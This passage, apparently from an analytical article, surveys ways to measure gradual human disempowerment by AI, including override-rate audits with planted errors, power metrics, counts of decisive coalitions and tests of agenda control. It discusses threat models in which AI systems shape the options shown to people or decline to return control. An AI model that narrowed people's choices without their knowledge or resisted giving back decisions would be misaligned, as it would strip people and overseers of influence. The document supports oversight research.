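The study can't explain the rest of the increase. New Claude models came out around then, but users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. As models made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people may also have left ratings to complain about them, which would have made personal conversations a larger part of the sample.

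Users gave conversations with potential for distortion more thumbs up than average. Conversations in which someone seemed to have adopted a false belief also scored above average, while those in which someone had acted and regretted it scored well below. User satisfaction is therefore a poor substitute for this measure. Developers also train their models on people's preferences, which could even increase distortion.

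The study is also limited as a measure of gradual disempowerment because, under its definition, people who see their situation clearly and act on their own values are empowered even if nothing they do has any effect. A population could get a perfect score and still have no influence over its economy or government. The results cover only Claude, but other companies could run the same test because Sharma and colleagues published their instructions for rating conversations.

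### Laws and the people who write them

The complexity of legislation, the first political indicator on the 2025 list, was growing long before AI could draft laws. In *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (2020), Katz and colleagues tracked the length, structure and cross-references of federal laws in the United States and Germany from 1994 to 2018. Both bodies of law grew considerably, mainly because the welfare state expanded.

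The indicator can also fail in the other direction. AI is good at plain language, so a legislature could have it write short, readable laws and pass them without changing a word. The indicator would improve while people's part in lawmaking shrank. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2023, when the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters. The councilman who proposed it, Ramiro Rosário, then revealed that ChatGPT had written it from a 49-word prompt, the Associated Press reported. Rosário chose the aim and the council voted for it, but the other members didn't know that the wording came from an AI.

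A better test of whether people understand the law would be to give them a statute and ask what it requires. To measure AI's role in writing laws, legislatures would have to record how each draft came about. At the moment, most of the evidence on AI in government consists of individual cases:

- The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that it would use AI to help write and amend its laws, and expected this to make lawmaking 70 percent faster, the Financial Times reported.
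- Two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, admitted in 2025 that their staff had used AI to prepare court orders that contained errors, according to Reuters.
- Members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches, as *Who's in Charge?* notes.
- Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they had spent about 20 seconds checking each target marked by an AI system called Lavender. The military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined targets independently.

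These cases show that officials use AI in all the areas on the 2025 list, but not how often. In one of the few measurements of frequency, Visokay and colleagues estimate that 5.8 percent of pages on .gov sites contain AI text, compared with 29.5 percent on .com sites. But text on public web pages is weak evidence of how officials make the decisions that matter most. The time they spend on each decision would be more informative, because a person who has 20 seconds, as in the disputed Lavender account, can do little more than approve.

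### Whether policy follows opinion

Political scientists have studied the effectiveness of democratic mechanisms for decades. They usually collect old survey questions about proposed policies and check which proposals the government later adopted. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page did this for 1,779 questions asked between 1981 and 2002, comparing the preferences of middle-income Americans, affluent Americans and organized interest groups. Once they took all three into account, the preferences of middle-income Americans had almost no effect on what the government did.

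Other researchers disputed how much this shows. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, pointed out that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on nearly 90 percent of the policies. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle-income group 47 percent. So most people often get the policies they want, but it is hard to tell whether their preferences are the cause.

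The same method could in principle include AI. Researchers would need a record of what AI systems advised officials to do, and could then look at the cases where that advice differed from public opinion. If policy increasingly followed the advice in those cases, people would be losing influence even if overall agreement between policy and opinion stayed high. Governments don't publish such records, and the method is slow, since Gilens and Page allowed four years for a proposal to become policy. It would also miss agenda control, where AI affects which proposals reach officials.

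If AI systems changed what voters wanted and the government then did it, policy would still follow opinion, and a responsiveness score would miss the AI's influence. Researchers therefore need to pair the score with a measure of where opinions come from, such as the persuasion experiments or the monitoring of conversations. A falling labor share could also weaken citizens' leverage years before the effect shows up in policy.

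### From money to political power

Researchers tracking AI's role in lobbying would have to separate it from older kinds of automation. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on its rules for internet providers, and the New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. The broadband industry had paid for millions of them, and a college student had generated another 7.7 million with ordinary software. AI can now word every fake comment differently, so they are harder to find and count.

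The US midterm elections of November 2026 are harder to classify. Campaigns and other groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). The multiple is so large mostly because they spent so little in 2024, less than about $63,000 by these figures.

AI made the content of these ads, but people chose to run them. About 90 percent came from Republican-affiliated groups, which suggests that human strategy strongly influenced who used the technology. An indicator based on content would record a steep rise in AI influence, while one based on decisions might record no change, or even a gain for the campaigns, which could now produce whatever they wanted more cheaply. Neither would show how the ads affected voters, because the $187 million measures only promotion.

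The $100 million political effort backed by Andreessen Horowitz is nearly the reverse, because people run it on behalf of the AI industry. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also backed it, with his own money. To tell the two cases apart, an indicator would have to record separately who paid for an ad, who chose its message and who or what made it. Campaign finance filings often show who paid, and detectors can estimate whether AI made the ad, but usually only the campaign knows who chose the message.

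## Telling help from lost influence, and knowing when to act

Most available figures measure how much people use AI, but heavy use doesn't by itself mean that anyone has lost influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this criticism of many proposed measures. If AI writes everyone's code, programmers may simply be getting more done. A useful measure has to distinguish this kind of augmentation from displacement, where people lose their say in the result, and even the Anthropic Economic Index doesn't reliably do that.

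### Control at different levels

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that would be met anyway don't count, so wanting the sun to rise doesn't give anyone control over it. People can also lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. A programmer who no longer writes any code has lost control of its wording, but she still controls the program if she can decide what it should do, notice when it does something else and get it changed. If she accepts whatever features the AI proposes, she has lost control at the higher level too, though AI writes 100 percent of the code in both cases.

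Chin and colleagues also argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because AI can disrupt things people rely on. That is a problem for any index that defines human influence as 1 minus AI's share.

The LessWrong post suggests testing how well people can predict the aspects of a system that matter to them. An artist with a particular picture in mind can try to paint it, whereas prompting an image generator is more like choosing among finished pictures. One commenter gave the example of a piano, which lets people compose music they could never work out with their voices alone. Programming sound waves directly can produce any sound, but it doesn't empower people in the same way.

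To run such a test, researchers could ask loan officers which applicants an AI system will reject and compare their answers with the system's decisions. But people can predict decisions they don't control, just as a prisoner may know exactly when the doors will lock. The test also works less well for creative work, because people often hire an architect for ideas they couldn't have predicted.

The post's simplest suggestion is to ask people whether they feel disempowered. Interviews can reveal pressures that usage figures don't show, but people may not notice a loss they find pleasant. In *Who's in Charge?*, for example, users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs. Many people in Iain Banks's Culture novels would probably say they are content, though they have no real power over the machine Minds. Another commenter asked whether the people in those novels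 are empowered or pets, or perhaps both.

### Whether reviewers still review

In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview from the US research organization RAND, its policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggested tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task an AI has authority over. He thinks the trend matters more than any single figure, because thousands of sensible decisions to delegate can together leave no human really deciding anything.

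A low override rate can mean that the advice is good or that reviewers are careless, so the LessWrong post proposes sending reviewers cases they should flag and checking whether they do. Airports test screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary bags.

Suppose two benefits offices each review 1,000 AI recommendations and override 20 of them. Auditors then add 50 recommendations that contain deliberate errors. Reviewers at the first office catch 45 of these, and those at the second catch 5. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, and all 20 overrides were correct, the first office probably received about 22 real errors and missed 2. The second office, with the same 2 percent override rate, probably received about 200 and missed 180.

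Another commenter on the post pointed out that the method has limits. Auditors will tend to plant the kinds of error they already expect. Reviewers may recognize a mistake but stay silent because they fear legal liability, or their organization may take months to act on what they report. An auditor would need to follow each planted error until someone corrected it and make sure it did no harm in the meantime.

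Boudreaux writes down his own ideas before he asks an AI anything, because he worries that he will accept whatever it gives him. An employer could turn this habit into another test by asking reviewers to record a decision before they see the AI's, then counting how often they change it. Some of those changes would come from good advice, so the employer would still have to check which decisions turned out better.

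### Power as the range of goals a person can reach

Some researchers define power mathematically, as the ability to reach many different goals. The LessWrong post recommends trying such definitions, but warns that a person hasn't gained much power if an AI gives them a remote control to the universe and never explains the buttons.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that deals with this case. For each goal a person might have, they calculate the chance that the person would reach it, with a discount for delay. The calculation can allow for what the person knows, how rationally the person acts and what other people do. The person's power, in bits, is then

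power = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + … + Cₙ²)

where C₁ to Cₙ are the chances of reaching each goal. Squaring the chances rewards reliability, so that a choice between two certain outcomes counts for more than a choice between two coin tosses. Any exponent above 1 would do this, but Heitzig and Potham argue that 2 is a natural choice.

Suppose the remote control has seven buttons, each with a different result, and its owner can also leave things as they are. An owner who knows what the buttons do can reach any of eight goals with certainty. Ignoring delay, that gives the owner log₂ 8, or 3 bits, of power. An owner who can only choose buttons at random has a one-in-seven chance of getting any particular result, but can still leave things as they are with certainty. This owner's power is log₂(1 + 7 × 1/49), or about 0.2 bits. An older measure, which considers only how strongly actions determine outcomes,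 gives 3 bits in both cases.

Heitzig and Potham's measure for whole populations gives most weight to the people with the least power. Adding a person who can get anything they want leaves the total unchanged. So a country couldn't raise its score much by making a few owners of AI companies even more powerful.

The result depends heavily on which goals researchers list. Suppose a person can choose freely among 1,000 private goals and 10 political ones, and then someone else takes over the political choice. If the researchers listed all 1,010 goals separately, the person's measured power falls only from 9.98 to 9.97 bits. If they listed every combination of a private and a political goal, it falls from 13.3 to 9.97 bits.

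Heitzig and Potham designed their measure as an objective for AI systems and worked through its consequences in simplified situations. To calculate it for a country, researchers would need a model of how the society works and how its people would behave under each possible goal. Nobody has a model that good, so for now the measure is more useful for clarifying what power means than as an indicator.

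### Counting decisive coalitions

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) instead ask which groups can settle a decision. Their model, which RAND published in April, draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A decisive coalition is a group whose agreement is enough to settle the matter, and it is minimal if it needs every member to do so. They propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition.

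A hypothetical committee of five shows how this could work. It decides by majority, so any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, and there are ten such coalitions. AI systems then replace the human members one at a time.

| AI members | Human share of seats | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 80% | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 60% | 1 | 9 | 0 |
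| 3 | 40% | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The human share of seats falls by 20 points each time an AI replaces a person, but people lose the ability to decide without AI much faster. With two AI members, the three people can still pass a proposal by themselves, but only if they all agree. With three AI members, the people can pass nothing without an AI vote, while the AI members can pass anything they agree on. The size of a minimal coalition is three throughout, so measuring only that size would not show this change.

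The numbers also don't reflect how members vote. Suppose the committee has two AI members that run on the same model and always vote alike. They need only one human ally to win, so if the three people voted at random, the AI pair would win seven times out of eight with 40 percent of the seats. But an AI member might also vote exactly as the person it replaced would have wanted, and then people would have lost little. Counting coalitions therefore isn't enough to tell help from lost influence.

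Decisive coalitions are also much harder to identify outside a committee with written rules. In a democracy, courts and constitutional protections can stop even a large majority of citizens from getting a particular thing done, so researchers would have to work out who is decisive for each kind of decision.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how close a society has come to this state. But the description also fits a human dictator, or a committee of five people that can act only by unanimous vote. Researchers would need to know who belongs to the coalition before concluding that people had lost their influence to AI.

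### Agenda control

Moon and Boudreaux describe three routes by which people can lose influence. Human disenfranchisement removes people from decisions, and AI enfranchisement gives AI systems decision-making power. In the committee, each replacement does both. The third is agenda control, where AI determines which options reach the people who choose. Boudreaux considers it the most subtle, because people don't know about the options they never see.

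Suppose five people vote on a plan for a city square after an AI has cut 40 proposals to a shortlist of three. People hold all five seats and form all ten minimal coalitions, so human influence is 100 percent by either count, even though no coalition can choose any of the 37 proposals the AI removed.

A shortlist can also help the committee. Its members may not have time to read 40 proposals, and an AI that picks the three they would have liked best saves them work while taking away little of their influence. To check whether the AI is doing this, auditors could put a few rejected proposals back on the list at random, without marking them. If the committee often prefers one of these, the AI's choices are changing the outcome. This test works only if somebody keeps the rejected proposals. It can't be used if the AI wrote the three options itself, because there is no larger set to draw from.

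Boudreaux told RAND that work had begun on "agency audits", which would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Developers already test whether new models could help with cyberattacks or increase biological risks. The audits would have to cover particular uses of a model as well as the model itself, because the same model can advise a committee, draw up its shortlist or vote.

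Moon and Boudreaux also want policymakers to consider minimum levels of human participation in decisive coalitions for democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. If a law instead set the minimum as a share of seats, even requiring humans to hold 60 percent would let the matched AI pair in the example win most votes. Neither kind of minimum, whether for decisive coalitions or for seats, would prevent agenda control.

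### Whether an indicator could give early warning

A warning is useful only if it comes while people can still recover their influence, and nobody knows when that stops being possible. Some theoretical models contain a tipping point. In an economic model described by MIT, AI agents that give people good information weaken people's incentive to learn for themselves, and everyone's shared knowledge depends on that learning. Modestly accurate AI can be a net benefit, but very accurate AI does more harm than good. The model has a critical threshold for the stock of shared knowledge, but it doesn't show a government how close its own society is to such a threshold.

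Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate the influence people have now from the chance that they will lose it for good. They describe present influence with a number from 0 to 1, but don't calibrate the scale or set a threshold on it. They also define the probability that people keep or regain meaningful influence if a particular hazardous process takes place. People might have little influence now but good prospects of regaining it, or the reverse. A warning has to be about the risk of permanent loss, but nearly all available indicators describe present influence.

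Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to regain control. AI systems already in charge would have to agree to give it back, people might no longer have the skills, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly and complicated. He and Moon recommend that organizations test whether they could restore human decision-making. A hospital could switch off its AI scheduling for a day to see whether staff still had the skills to do the work. This wouldn't show whether a powerful AI, or a company that profits from it, would let them take over permanently. It also wouldn't show whether every hospital could switch off its AI at once, because a single hospital can borrow staff from others during a drill.

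Delay is another problem. Chin and colleagues include lagging indicators among the ways people can lose control. If a statistic comes out a year late and a law takes two years to pass, the warning has to appear in the data at least three years before the point of no return. If the decline is speeding up, a forecast based on a steady rate will put that point too late. Expert forecasts, as in the planned Gradual Disempowerment Index, could give earlier warning, but forecasters have no past cases of permanent disempowerment by AI to learn from.

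Governments that act on an indicator can also make it less reliable. Douglas raised this problem, which economists call Goodhart's law, in his follow-up to *Gradual Disempowerment*. If a regulator required reviewers to override 5 percent of AI recommendations, they could meet the quota by reversing trivial ones. If it required ten minutes per case, they could leave the file open while they did something else. Planted errors are harder to game, provided reviewers can't tell which cases the auditors added. Douglas thinks red tape against gradual disempowerment is "basically doomed in the long term" but crucial in the short term, so it may only need to work for a while.

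Douglas also raised the possibility that governments may want less human influence, and such governments could use the indicators to reduce it. A ministry that wanted fewer obstacles could use override rates to find the officials who still say no. This is a good reason for someone outside government to collect at least some of the figures.

### Whether people would act anyway

Another objection to special indicators is that people would see the harm coming and stop it, especially with help from advanced AI. Douglas lists similar arguments among the most prominent replies to the 2025 paper, namely that humanity will naturally have incentives to solve these problems and that people can use aligned AI (AI that does what its users intend) to do so. The objection has some force because much of the change would happen in public over several years, and a faithful AI adviser could tell people that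 they were losing influence.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that a company or government can feel competitive pressure even if it knows exactly where the trend leads. Foresight helps only if enough rivals agree to hold back together. Duvenaud also told Wiblin that the English aristocrats could see what was happening, so foresight alone didn't protect their position. But industrialization eventually benefited many other people, who had little reason to stop it. A loss of influence that threatened nearly everyone should meet more resistance.

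Douglas warns against treating competition as the whole problem. Technology can also make people self-destructive, as some drugs do, even when nobody gains a competitive advantage from it. An agreement among rivals would not prevent that kind of harm.

Where competition is the main obstacle, though, indicators could help verify agreements as well as give warning. Companies or countries that agree to leave certain decisions to people need a way to check that the others do so. Planted-error tests could provide one if outside auditors ran them, since companies and governments reporting their own results would have a reason to make them look good.
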